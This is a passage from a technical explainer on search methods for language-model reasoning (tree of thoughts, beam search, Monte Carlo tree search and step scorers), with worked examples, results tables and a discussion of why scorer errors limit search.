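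With only eight candidates per segment, and so 6.3% of the computation, TreeBoN won 55% of comparisons with best-of-128. A win rate over 100 prompts has a standard error of up to 5 points, so the two methods could be evenly matched, but even a tie would mean TreeBoN needed far less computation for the same quality. The bound on reach makes this result plausible. With eight candidates, four drafts per survivor and four segments, TreeBoN can make a reply up to 8 × 4³ = 512 times as probable, compared with at most 128 times for best-of-128. The full version has a bound of 8,192. Each additional segment multiplies the bound by four, and in tests on AlpacaFarm with the same total amount of text, dividing the replies into more segments consistently raised the win rate.

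## Tree of thoughts

The beam search experiments scored steps with separate networks that had to be trained. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used the language model itself. The model proposes possible next steps in response to one prompt and rates how promising each resulting position is in response to another, while an ordinary program handles the search. The method needs no training, but someone has to write the prompts and make four choices for each kind of task.

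### The four choices

Yao and colleagues call each step a thought, and the first choice is how long to make it. A thought has to be short enough for the model to draft well and long enough for it to rate, so they use one equation for an arithmetic puzzle, one word for a crossword and a short plan for creative writing.

The program can propose thoughts in two ways. It can draw them independently, which works well for something as varied as a plan. Independent draws of a short equation would often repeat each other, so for short thoughts the program prompts the model for a list of different next steps in one output. The entries in such a list aren't independent draws from the base model, so the limit of a factor of *k* per step doesn't strictly apply to them. An equation that the model would rarely write as a single next step may well appear sixth on such a list.

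The model can rate each partial solution separately, giving it a number or a label after a few quick trial calculations. It can also compare several partial solutions and vote for the best. Voting suits qualities that are hard to score in isolation, such as the coherence of a passage.

The last choice is the search order. Breadth-first search keeps the *b* best partial solutions at each depth, which makes it a form of step-level beam search. Depth-first search follows the most promising path until it ends or its rating falls to a set threshold, then backtracks and tries the next candidate. Yao and colleagues use breadth-first search for trees of at most three steps and depth-first search for crosswords, which take five to ten steps. If one word leaves another entry starting with "tzxc", the program can backtrack and try a different word.

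### One puzzle, step by step

In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers into an expression that equals 24, using each number exactly once. A solution takes three thoughts, each replacing two numbers with their sum, difference, product or quotient.

For 4, 9, 10 and 13, the program first prompts the model for possible equations. It then prompts the model three times for each set of remaining numbers to rate whether they can reach 24, as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". If the first equation is 4 + 9 = 13, the remaining numbers are 10, 13 and 13. The model tries (13 − 10) × 13 = 39 and 10 + 13 + 13 = 36, and rates the set "impossible". The table adds seven other proposed equations with illustrative ratings, and its last column is simple arithmetic.

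| Proposal | Numbers left | Rating | Can they reach 24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | sure | yes |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | sure | yes |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | maybe | yes |
| 9 − 4 = 5 | 5, 10, 13 | maybe | no |
| 10 − 9 = 1 | 1, 4, 13 | maybe | no |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | impossible | no |
| 4 × 9 = 36 | 10, 13, 36 | impossible | no |
| 9 × 10 = 90 | 4, 13, 90 | impossible | no |

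With *b* = 5, the program drops the bottom three and prompts the model for further equations from each of the remaining five. From 6, 9 and 13, the model might propose 13 − 6 = 7, which leaves 7 and 9 and cannot make 24, or 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4 and 6. The third step is 4 × 6 = 24, and the model writes out the answer as (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24.

The program converts the ratings to numbers so that it can rank the candidates. A Wolfram Cloud notebook that reimplements the method counts "sure" as 20, "likely" (its word for "maybe") as 1 and "impossible" as 0.1, then adds up each candidate's three ratings. A candidate rated "sure" twice and "likely" once scores 41, while one rated "likely" three times scores 3.

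The ratings are rough. A worked example in the notebook's rating prompt labels 5, 6 and 6 as only "likely" after two failed attempts, although 5 × 6 − 6 is 24. On another puzzle, GPT-4 gave the same label to 6, 9 and 10, which can't make 24. These mistakes matter little as long as the right candidate stays among the five kept.

The notebook also shows a single attempt failing on this puzzle. GPT-4 started correctly with 13 − 9 = 4 but continued with 4 × 4 = 16, which left 10 and 16, two numbers that can't make 24. It arrived at 26 and wrongly concluded that the puzzle had no solution.

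### One hundred puzzles

In May 2023, Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on puzzles 901 to 1,000 from a set of 1,362 sorted by how long people need to solve them. These puzzles are relatively hard, but according to a dataset page on Hugging Face, people solve 80% to 90% of them, usually in 10 to 15 seconds.

With direct prompting, the model saw five worked examples and then had to write the expression straight away. Chain-of-thought prompting added the three intermediate equations to each example so that the model would write them too.

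| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Direct prompting, average of single samples | 7.3% |
| Chain of thought, average of single samples | 4.0% |
| Chain of thought, most common of 100 answers | 9.0% |
| Direct prompting, up to 10 rounds of correction | 27% |
| Direct prompting, best of 100 | 33% |
| Chain of thought, best of 100 | 49% |
| Tree of thoughts, 1 state kept | 45% |
| Tree of thoughts, 5 states kept | 74% |

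The best-of-100 rows directly compare sampling with stepwise choice. In these rows, a puzzle counts as solved if any of the 100 samples is correct, as if a perfect outcome scorer had chosen among them, so poor selection can't explain the lower scores. When it kept five states, the tree search solved 25 more puzzles than the best of 100 chains of thought. The standard error of that difference is about 7 points if the two results are treated as independent, so chance is unlikely to explain it. When it kept one state, the search solved about as many puzzles as the best of 100 chains of thought.

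But the methods differ in more than the timing of selection. The tree search also uses lists of distinct proposals, and its ratings include trial calculations that sometimes find the rest of the solution. Some of the gain may come from these differences, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects from that of the timing.

### How rare the solutions were

Correct solutions were uncommon but not astronomically rare. On average, a chain of thought succeeded about once in 25 attempts. If every puzzle had that success rate, 100 samples would have solved 98% of them instead of 49%, so the rates must vary widely. A puzzle with an even chance of being solved in 100 samples has a success rate of about 0.7% per sample, or a surprisal of 5 nats, which is a reasonable guess for a typical puzzle in this set. For the 51 puzzles that no chain of thought solved, we can infer only that each success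 rate is probably below about 3%. Some of these rates may be much lower, but the data give no evidence that any are close to 10⁻²⁰.

In the error analysis, around 60% of the chains of thought could no longer reach a solution after the first equation, which the model determines in its first few tokens, for example "4 + 9". The first step was therefore right about 40% of the time. Since 4% of all attempts succeeded, the model got the remaining steps right in about one in ten of the attempts where the first step was right.

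These averages allow a rough estimate of what perfect step ratings would save. If the second and third steps are equally likely to be right, each has a probability of about 0.32. Redrafting each step until it is right then takes 2.5 + 3.2 + 3.2, or about 9 drafts. Sampling whole solutions takes 25 attempts of three steps each, or 75 steps. The saving is only about eightfold because the solution has only three steps. The experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't test the much larger gains that the theory allows for long solutions.

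### Cost per puzzle

Most of the model calls are for rating candidates. With five states kept and eight proposals from each, the program makes 11 proposal calls and gets 88 candidates. Rating each one three times takes another 264 calls. Yao and colleagues compared the methods by the number of tree nodes visited, counting each complete sample as one node. That count leaves out the ratings, so it doesn't show which method used less compute.

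*Framework of Thoughts* (Fricke, Malberg and Groh, 2026) repeated the tree search on the same 100 puzzles with the cheaper GPT-4o. The search solved 63% of them, at an average cost of 29.6 US cents per puzzle. Each puzzle took 13 minutes when the calls were made one after another and 31 seconds when they were made in parallel. Different branches often lead to the same numbers. For example, all three promising openings above can lead to 4 and 6. Reusing earlier answers within a puzzle cut the cost to 25.1 cents, and reusing them across puzzles cut it to 16.1 cents. Tuning the settings and the number of examples raised accuracy only to 66%.

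Other set-ups need fewer calls. *Tree-of-Experience* (2026) reports 51.7 calls per puzzle and 64.9% accuracy for its version of tree of thoughts. When the program could use lessons stored from earlier puzzles, it needed 11.0 calls and solved 85.3%. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reached 81% with a different search algorithm and 15,300 tokens per puzzle, counting the better of two runs.

### Newer models without outside search

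The 2023 figures are out of date, but better models did not close the gap at once. *MDToC* (2025) still reported that GPT-4o scored 9% with chain of thought and 88% with tree of thoughts. Reasoning models, which can try and discard steps inside one long output, do much better even without an outside program. In *Large Language Models in Numberland* (2025), OpenAI's o1 solved 73% of an easier set of problems and 27% of a harder one. Its arithmetic was sound, but it often failed to find a solution and wrongly concluded that none existed.

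*A Fragile Number Sense* (Rahman and Mishra, 2025) tested three newer reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and DeepSeek R1, in June 2025 without letting them run code. They still struggled to search efficiently. Each prompt contained 25 puzzles, whereas GPT-4 got one at a time in the 2023 experiment, so the two tests aren't directly comparable.

Later results suggest that the game no longer requires a tree search outside the model. In *MIRAGE* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 99.2% of another set of puzzles, averaging 1.13 differently framed attempts per puzzle. *TSLM* (2026) describes a model that learned from written-out search trees and reached 100% by producing such a tree itself.

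A conventional program can solve the puzzle almost instantly by checking every sequence of steps. There are at most 3,888 sequences, because there are at most 36 possible first steps, 18 second steps and 6 third steps. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) calculates that a classical planning method could prune 88.2% of the states on average by discarding those that contain nothing new. Success at this puzzle is therefore weak evidence that a search can handle the much larger tree of a long proof.

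### Policy-guided search on a fixed budget

If ratings take up most of the calls, one way to save computation is to do without them. Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, adapted a method called Levin tree search, which uses the probabilities that the model has already computed while writing the thoughts. The program always continues from the unfinished text with the lowest cost, where

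cost = number of thoughts so far / joint probability of those thoughts.

Suppose the model gives opening A a probability of 0.51 and opening B 0.49. The program extends A first because its ratio of depth to probability is lower, at 1/0.51, or 1.96, against 2.04 for B. If A has two continuations with a probability of 0.5 each, both have a ratio of 2/0.255, or 7.8, so the program turns to B. If B has a single continuation with a probability close to 1, its ratio is only about 4.1, so the program follows it next. A depth-first search guided by the same probabilities would explore everything under A before it tried B.

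The program is guaranteed to extend at most a certain number of unfinished texts before it reaches a finished one. This limit is the lowest ratio of number of thoughts to probability among the finished texts in the sampled tree. If the text with the lowest ratio has four thoughts with a probability of 0.5 each, the limit is 4/0.0625, or 64. If it is a 20-step solution with a probability of 10⁻²⁰, the limit is 2 × 10²¹, which is also the number of steps that best-of-*n* needs on average. The program may extend fewer texts, but the guarantee offers no advantage over sampling for very improbable text. The program also stops at the first finished text, whether or not it is correct.

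Pendurkar and Sharon tested small models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and drew up to three thoughts from each state. The budget was the number of thoughts, and a thought counted twice if the model also had to rate it. The tasks were Blocksworld (planning how to restack blocks), PrOntoQA (chains of logical deduction) and sorting five numbers by swapping pairs. They left out the Game of 24 because over 40% of the steps the smallest model proposed were invalid. In the main comparison, they set each budget so that depth-first search could finish every problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with Llama 3.1 8B.

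| Task | Policy-guided | Depth-first |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 2 steps | 33.3 | 20.0 |
| Blocksworld, 4 steps | 28.6 | 19.0 |
| Blocksworld, 12 steps | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| Sorting | 47.0 | 47.0 |
| PrOntoQA | 70.4 | 49.0 |

Policy-guided search matched or beat depth-first search for every model and task in this comparison. In separate tests of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model across a range of budgets, depth-first search was slightly ahead at one intermediate budget. Beam search did well on the two-step Blocksworld problems but fell behind on harder ones, because extending three states at every depth used up the budget.

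## Monte Carlo tree search

Tree of thoughts rates a position when the search first reaches it and keeps that rating. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) passes through the same tree many times and revises its estimates after every pass, so a step that was rated poorly at first can get a higher rating if its continuations do well. Researchers developed MCTS for games such as Go, where it led to programs that beat the best human players, and later adapted it to language models.

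### One pass through the tree

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, divide each pass into four stages:

1. Selection: starting at the root, the program follows the branch with the highest selection score, and repeats this until it reaches a position with an untried branch.
2. Expansion: it adds that branch to the tree.
3. Evaluation: it estimates the value of the new position, either with a rollout to the end or with a network trained to predict the result.
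4. Backup: it adds the result to the running average of every position on the path and raises their visit counts by one.

The selection score has to balance branches that have done well against branches that the program has hardly tried. The classic rule, called UCT, dates from 2006:

score = *Q* + *c* √(ln *N* / *n*).

*Q* is the branch's average result so far, *n* is its number of visits, *N* is the number of visits to the position above it, and *c* sets the strength of the exploration bonus. Suppose a program is choosing between three opening steps for a proof, with *c* = 1, and each rollout scores 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise. After ten passes, the numbers might be:

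| First step | Visits | Successes | *Q* | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 1.28 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 1.21 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.07 | 1.57 |

A has the best average, but the program follows C because it has tried C only twice. It adds a new continuation below C and runs a rollout from there. If the rollout fails, C's average drops to 0.33 and its score to 1.23, which is below A's 1.29, so the program follows A on the next pass. If the rollout succeeds, C's average rises to 0.67 and its score is 1.56, so the program follows C again.

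When the passes run out, a game program usually plays the most visited move, but a program looking for a proof can return any complete proof that the checker accepted.

### Weighting the bonus by the prior

Under UCT an untried branch has an unlimited bonus, so the program has to try every branch once before it compares any of them. This is wasteful with up to 361 legal moves in Go and hopeless with 50,000 tokens. The usual remedy is to multiply the bonus by the prior *P*, the probability that a trained model gives the step before the search has examined it:

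score = *Q* + *cP*√*N* / (1 + *n*).

*Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, de Vries and colleagues, 2026) sets out a version in which *c* grows slowly with the number of visits. With the paper's settings, it starts at 1.25 and reaches about 1.66 after 10,000 visits. The bonus of an untried step is now finite, so an improbable step may wait a long time for its first visit.

In a position with 10,000 visits and *c* = 2, a familiar step might have a prior of 0.5, an average of 0.50 and 8,000 visits. Its bonus is 2 × 0.5 × 100 / 8,001, or 0.0125, so it scores 0.5125. An untried step with a prior of 0.0001 has a bonus of 0.02, so the program will try it only if its starting value is above 0.4925.

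No pass has gone through the rare step yet, so the programmer has to choose its starting value, and this choice greatly affects how soon the search first tries the step. The table shows how many passes through this position that takes if the familiar step keeps its average of 0.50 and 80% of the visits.

| Starting value of untried steps | Passes before the first try |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6,250 |
| 0.48 | 21,000 |
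| 0.40 | 260,000 |
| 0 | 6.3 million |

Plain sampling would propose the step about once in 10,000 draws, so the prior-weighted rule is hardly faster than sampling even with a generous starting value, and far slower with a pessimistic one. If untried steps start at a disadvantage *g*, the search takes roughly (*g*/*cP*)² passes to try a given step, so a step that is ten times rarer takes a hundred times as many passes.

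Oren and colleagues describe a common convention in which an untried step's starting value is a blend of the value network's estimate and the prior-weighted average value of the tried steps. If the only other tried step in this example has a prior of 0.3 and a value of 0.40, the blend is about 0.46 after 10,000 visits, which is too low for the search to try the rare step. For the two older methods in their own comparison, they rescaled the values and then started untried actions at 0.

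The advantage over sampling comes after the first try. If the rare step's first evaluation is 0.70, its score becomes 0.71, well above 0.5125, so the program returns to it on the next pass and keeps returning as long as its average stays high enough. If both values had been available from the start, the search would have made only about 500 of the 10,000 visits to the familiar step.

### Move 37

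A well-known earlier example also involves a probability of about 0.0001. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game astonished the commentators. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would play that move at about 1 in 10,000. It had learned to make such estimates from records of human games, and its search used them as priors.

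Drawing 10,000 moves according to these estimates would probably have produced move 37 at least once, but it would not have shown that the move was good. AlphaGo's search played out continuations of the move and scored many of the resulting positions with a value network, which had learned from games that the program played against itself. The move's low prior came from human games, and the evidence in its favor had to come from search and self-play. Their contributions are hard to separate because the averages that the search compared were partly based on the value network's estimates.

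The rules of Go also helped, because they let the program list every legal move. Even the least likely move was therefore a candidate in the tree, whereas a language model's proposals would usually not include an equally improbable line of text.

### Search with a penalty for leaving the prior

The prior-weighted rule has a second interpretation, which also explains how far a search can move from its prior. After many passes, the branches that still receive visits have about the same score. If we call this common score α and solve for *n*, a branch's share of the visits is about

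*n*/*N* ≈ (*c*/√*N*) × *P* / (α − *Q*).

According to Oren and colleagues, a 2020 paper by Grill and colleagues proved a more exact version. The visit shares track the policy π that maximises

Σ π(*a*) *Q*(*a*) − λ × *D*(π, prior),

where *D* is a KL divergence between the two distributions and λ depends on the number of visits. In other words, the program searches for high value and pays a penalty for departing from the prior. In the approximation above, *c*/√*N* has the role of λ. With *c* = 2 it is 0.2 after 100 visits and 0.02 after 10,000, so the prior counts for less and less as evidence accumulates.

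In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) deliberately used such a penalty to keep search close to a policy trained to imitate people. They wanted programs that play well but remain understandable to human partners. In chess and Go, the penalised search played better than imitation alone and also predicted human moves better, plausibly because people look ahead too and a network that only imitates their moves captures this poorly.

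If the penalty is λ times the KL divergence of π from the prior, the best policy is

π(*a*) ∝ *P*(*a*) × e^(*Q*(*a*)/λ).

The two steps from before have priors of 0.5 and 0.0001 and values of 0.50 and 0.70. If the program chooses only between them with λ = 0.1, the rare step's advantage of 0.2 in value multiplies its odds by e², or 7.4, and the program chooses it 0.15% of the time. With λ = 0.02, the factor is e¹⁰, or 22,000, and the program chooses the rare step 81% of the time. With a constant penalty and values between 0 and 1, no step can become more than e^(1/λ) times as probable as it was under the prior, however long the search runs.

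### Rewards that come only at the end

All of these rules depend on informative values. In the 20-step solution where each right step has a probability of 0.1, a rollout from the start succeeds with a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Even a rollout that starts after 15 right steps succeeds with a probability of only 10⁻⁵. If the only reward is a check of the finished solution, practically every rollout scores 0.

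Until a rollout succeeds, all the backed-up results are the same, so every *Q* is zero and the bonus alone determines which branch the program takes. UCT then spreads its visits evenly, while the prior-weighted rule follows the base model's preferences, as plain sampling does. With ten candidates at each position, 10,000 evenly spread passes fill the tree about four steps deep. Even from a correct position at that depth, a rollout succeeds with a probability of only 10⁻¹⁶. A budget a thousand times larger adds three levels and raises that probability to 10⁻¹³.

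The difference has to come from a learned value or an intermediate signal, such as the number of goals still open in a proof assistant. A value network that rates right positions even slightly higher than wrong ones lets the search compare them at the first step.

Training such a network requires examples of success. In Go, self-play always provides them, because one side wins every game even if both play badly. A model that attempts hard proofs may produce only failures, and a network trained on them will predict failure everywhere. One way to avoid this is to start with easier problems. Another is to start near the end of a known solution. With 18 of the 20 steps in place, 1% of rollouts succeed, which is enough to learn from. The starting point can then be moved back one step at a time.

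### DeepSeek's attempt

DeepSeek tried to apply AlphaGo's training method to language while developing its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists this among its unsuccessful attempts. The language model divided its answers into smaller parts, and a tree search guided by a pre-trained value model looked for answers to a set of questions. DeepSeek then trained both models on the answers found and repeated the process, hoping that each round would improve the next.

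The report gives two reasons for the failure. One is that text has exponentially more possible continuations than chess. DeepSeek limited how many times the search could extend each node. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that this limit could leave the model stuck in local optima, solutions that look better than their neighbours but are not the best available. In the 20-step example, with a limit of four continuations per position and a 0.1 chance that each is right, 66% of positions on the right path have no right continuation, and further passes will never add one.

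The other reason is that DeepSeek found it hard to train a value model accurate enough to judge individual steps. In AlphaGo, better search produced better training data for the value network, and the improved network made the search better again. DeepSeek couldn't reproduce this cycle. It concluded that tree search can improve answers if a good value model already exists, but that it remains difficult for a model to keep improving through its own searches. This was one laboratory's early attempt, so it doesn't show that the approach can't work.

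*DeepSearch* (2025) limits the size of the tree by using steps of 256 tokens, so a response of up to 16,384 tokens has at most about 64 steps. In a comparison with steps of 128, 512 and 1,024 tokens, 256 gave the best compromise between coverage, stable training and compute. Longer steps made the tree narrower and the search less likely to find a correct solution. However, Zhang and colleagues cite *DeepSearch* as evidence that training with tree search may bring only modest gains over training on complete sampled answers.

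### Settings and suitable tasks

Wei and colleagues' survey collects typical settings for language models. The table gives the main ones.

| Task | Rollouts | Depth | Source of scores | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and logic | 16–128 | 8–20 | Step scorer or self-assessment | Average or sum |
| Code | 16–64 | not given | Running the program | Maximum |
| Questions that need retrieved documents | not given | 3–5 | Step and outcome scorers | Minimum |
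| Agents that act in an environment | 20–50 | Length of the task | Progress, success and cost | Maximum of averages |

These budgets are far smaller than the thousands of passes in the Go example. With 128 rollouts, an outcome check alone gives the search useful information only if the search has reached a position with a success rate of around 1% or more. In the 20-step problem, the success rate first reaches that level two steps before the end. For longer problems, nearly all the guidance has to come from the step scorer.

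The choice in the backup column especially affects rare solutions. If one of 50 rollouts through a branch succeeds, averaging gives the branch a value of 0.02, while taking the maximum gives it a value of 1. Taking the maximum sends the search straight back to a branch with a rare success, but it also keeps every score that the scorer mistakenly set too high. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend the maximum for tasks with a reliable pass-or-fail check, such as code, and averaging for mathematics, where the scores vary more.

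According to the survey, search helps most when a program can reliably verify the finished answer. In mathematics and programming, papers routinely report gains of 10% to 40% over greedy decoding. Greedy decoding is a weak baseline, because best-of-*n* with the same checker would also improve on it. Search usually helps little with open-ended writing, and easy problems don't justify the extra computation. If checking uses most of the computation, the program can't explore far enough to benefit. The survey suggests spending roughly 20% to 30% of the computation on evaluation.

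### Branches that differ only in wording

Unlike a move in Go, an idea in text can be worded in many ways, and a search that treats each wording as a separate branch counts visits to each one separately. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, one branch uses a substitution method and has eight visits. A second branch uses the same substitution in different words, and a third takes a different approach based on a product identity. The second and third branches have one visit each, so UCT gives them the same exploration bonus, although only the third contains a new idea.

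Zhang and colleagues call this count fragmentation and calculate what it costs. Their first theorem concerns a single choice that the program makes *T* times. The available actions fall into groups of equivalent wordings, and only one action is best. Regret is the total score lost compared with always choosing that action. If group *g* has *m*_g wordings and its expected score is Δ_g below the best, then for large *T*

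regret with separate counts ≈ 2 ln *T* × Σ *m*_g/Δ_g,
regret with shared counts ≈ 2 ln *T* × Σ 1/Δ_g.

If every inferior group has *m* wordings, the ratio of wasted visits with separate counts to wasted visits with shared counts tends to *m*. For example, suppose one inferior approach has ten wordings, each 0.2 below the best. Over 10,000 choices, the leading terms give about 4,600 wasted visits with separate counts and 460 with shared ones. A second theorem gives the same ratio for a whole tree with fixed scores at its leaves, where the waste adds up along the best path.

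The theorems assume that the program knows which branches are equivalent, and they are about UCT, whose bonus ignores the prior. Under the prior-weighted rule, a branch's share of visits is proportional to its prior. Ten wordings that split one branch's prior equally therefore get about as many visits in total as that branch would, provided each wording gets more than a few. Equivalent branches should thus waste less exploration under this rule than under UCT.

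In practice nobody supplies the groups, so Zhang and colleagues' method, LPC-MCTS, estimates familiarity from the language model's internal activations. Each time the model produces an internal state, the program pairs the state with a fresh list of random values, each +1 or −1, and trains a small additional network to predict the list from the state. The best prediction for a state seen *n* times is the average of its *n* lists, and the expected square of each entry in that average is 1/*n*, so small predictions indicate a familiar state. Because similar states lead to similar predictions, exploring one wording should also raise the estimated count for another that produces a similar state.

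They tested the method with two small models on five sets of mathematics competition problems. The table gives the average percentage correct over 16 answers per problem.

| Counts in training | Method for answering | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | MCTS, ordinary counts | 27.83 | 62.13 |
| Learned | Plain sampling | 24.25 | 54.00 |
| Learned | MCTS, ordinary counts | 29.00 | 63.79 |
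| Learned | MCTS, learned counts | 32.79 | 66.50 |

With the same trained model, replacing the ordinary counts with learned ones raised accuracy by 3.79 and 2.71 points. On question answering with a search tool, the same change added only about half a point. The search trees there had fewer genuinely different first steps, an average of 1.82 against 4.05 in mathematics, so there was less to gain from telling them apart. The learned counts also reduced generated tokens by 42% for the larger model and 22% for the smaller one, though the time per answer hardly changed.

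It is less clear that the gains come from the mechanism in the theorems. The network was frozen while the models answered, so a visit to one branch didn't raise the count of any other. The bonus worked as a preference for ideas that had been unfamiliar in training. Zhang and colleagues also measured the sharing of counts between branches directly and found it weak. After 16 updates on one branch, the estimated count rose by 5.5% for a sibling with the same approach and fell by 3.2% for one with a different approach.

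The experiment also provides little evidence about rare answers. The program had no answer key and no checker, so it gave +1 to final answers that agreed with the current majority and −1 to all others. A correct answer that only one path reached would have scored −1, and the search would have moved away from it.

### Many paths at once

An ordinary MCTS pass depends on the results of the passes before it, which makes the method slow on hardware built to do many calculations at once. If several passes start together, they all follow the same highest-scoring path. A common workaround records a temporary loss on a path still being evaluated, so that the next pass takes a different one. The passes must still choose their paths one after another.

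Particle MCTS draws the paths at random instead. At each position, it chooses actions with probabilities proportional to *P* × e^(β*Q*), where β grows with the number of visits. To avoid duplicates, it flattens these probabilities by raising them to the power 1/1.5 and rescaling. An action that was 5,000 times less probable than another is then only about 290 times less probable. The program weights each path by the ratio of its intended probability to the one used, so improbable actions get more tries without distorting the averages.

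Another change addresses averages that are too pessimistic. If nine of ten continuations lead to disaster and the tenth wins, the position is good for any player who can spot the tenth. But ordinary backup counts each disaster against every earlier position on the path, so a promising line can look bad until the search finds the winning continuation. Particle MCTS recalculates the choice probabilities after each new evaluation and gives a disastrous action less weight before backing up its result.

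Oren and colleagues tested the method on chess, Go, other games and simulated robots, where it matched or beat the versions with temporary losses for the same number of passes and parallel paths. They also tested it with a language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on 200 small Sokoban puzzles, in which the player had to push one box onto a target and a solution took at most 20 moves. The program ran eight rounds of search per move, each with 1 to 32 paths, and scored new positions by playing random moves from them. Results improved with more paths, and Oren and colleagues again report strong performance against the older methods.

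The Sokoban set-up also shows how a small sample of proposals limits the search. The program estimated the prior at each position from eight answers by the language model. A move that the model suggests once in 10,000 times would appear among those eight at only one position in 1,250. If the program uses the raw frequencies, a missing move has a prior of zero. Because the rule multiplies by the prior, the search would then never choose that move, whatever its value.

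## How errors in the step scorer defeat the search

A step scorer influences every step of a search, so its mistakes compound along the sequence, as its benefits do. If the search has found a correct path but the scorer wrongly discards it 5% of the time at each step, the path survives 20 steps with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%, and 100 steps with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. The scorer's error rate would have to be below 0.7% per step for the path to have an even chance of surviving 100 steps.

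If the errors are independent and a reliable checker can test the finished answers, the program can run the search again. With a 0.6% chance of success per run, it needs about 170 runs on average, still very few compared with 10¹⁰⁰ complete drafts. But a trained network gives the same text the same score every time, so if it underrates the one idea that a proof needs, every run will discard that idea.

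Accepting wrong steps can do even more damage. Suppose one draft in ten is right, and the scorer accepts every right step but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 200 drafts, it accepts 20 right steps and 9 wrong ones, so an accepted step is right only 69% of the time. The chance that 20 accepted steps in a row are all right is 0.06%. If only one draft in 1,000 is right, an accepted step is right 2% of the time. A scorer that works well for ordinary steps can therefore be nearly useless at the rare step that an improbable solution depends on.

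### Small biases and late scores

Rohatgi and colleagues give two examples in which a scorer's estimates are always close to the true values, yet the search goes wrong. In both, a program samples each step with probability proportional to the base model's probability times the estimated value.

In one example, the model writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and a text succeeds if it contains no c. The scorer recognises every c but overrates texts that end in a by a factor of 1 + ε. With ε = 0.1, the program writes a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. A text of 100 letters then has about 52 a's instead of 50, which is well within normal variation. A text of 10,000 letters has about 5,238 instead of 5,000, a difference of nearly five standard deviations. At that length, the distribution of the program's texts barely overlaps with that of a fair sample of successful texts. Over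 *H* steps, the distance between the two distributions grows in proportion to ε√*H* until it nears its maximum.

All of these texts still avoid the letter c, so the bias does no harm to someone who will accept any such text. In a search for a proof, a similar bias would do harm if the scorer gave higher scores to a style of argument that rarely leads to one.

In the other example, the model writes random bits and the reward is the share of ones. With exact values, the program would write a one 73% of the time. But the scorer gives each text the value it had before its last bit was added. Both candidates for the next bit therefore get the same score, and the program chooses between them at random. Its output is no better than the base model's, although every score is within a factor of two of the true value. The score reflects the chosen bit one step later, but a program that only moves forward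 cannot go back and change it.

Errors in the scorer don't always grow with the length of the text. Rohatgi and colleagues show that if the estimated values are the exact values for a slightly different goal, the output is off only by as much as that goal differs from the intended one, however long the text is. Training a network to predict each value separately doesn't ensure that its estimates meet this condition.

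### When repeated sampling overtakes search

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how search with learned scorers performs as its budget grows. They tested two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH). They used step-level beam search, with eight drafts of the next step for each text in the beam. One type of scorer estimated the chance of reaching the right answer, and the other estimated whether the steps were correct. A problem counted as solved if any finished solution was right.

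With a single finished solution, search was clearly better than sampling; on GSM8K, search with the step-correctness scorer led by more than 20 percentage points. Sampling had overtaken it by 16 solutions and was about 5 points ahead at 32. On MATH, search with the scorer that predicted success fell behind sampling at 4 solutions and was about 20 points behind at 32.

These budgets count finished solutions. The search drafted eight candidates for each text it kept, so it generated roughly eight times as much text as sampling did for the same number of solutions. But independent samples vary more than solutions from one beam, which often share a beginning, and that variety helps when one right answer is enough.

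The table shows, in percentage points, how search's lead over sampling changed with difficulty for DeepSeekMath. Negative numbers mean sampling solved more problems. In the last two rows, the training data contained no problems of the level tested.

| MATH level | Success predictor, 1 solution | Success predictor, 32 solutions | Step-correctness scorer, 1 solution | Step-correctness scorer, 32 solutions |
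|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 11.6 | −3.1 | 8.5 | −11.6 |
| 2 | 23.0 | −6.0 | 18.9 | −24.4 |
| 3 | 21.3 | −15.6 | 12.1 | −42.5 |
| 4 | 17.7 | −19.3 | 13.5 | −43.8 |
| 5 (hardest) | 7.0 | −23.9 | 2.5 | −37.8 |
| 4, unseen | 14.1 | −25.8 | 8.1 | −46.1 |
| 5, unseen | 1.2 | −32.8 | 5.0 | −39.1 |

Search lost the most on hard problems, where stepwise selection should help most. The step-correctness scorer may have done worse partly because its public training data was noisy and lacked some labels.

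Yu and colleagues examined failed searches that kept 8 of 64 candidates at each step. They completed each candidate several times and called it valid if at least one completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the model and data, the model had drafted valid candidates at some step and the search had discarded all of them. In the rest, the model hadn't drafted any valid candidates at some step.

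On MATH, a candidate counted as valid if at least one of 16 completions from it succeeded, so a candidate with only a 5% chance of success per completion had a 56% chance of counting as valid. Some of the discarded valid paths were therefore unlikely to succeed, and even an accurate scorer might have ranked them low.

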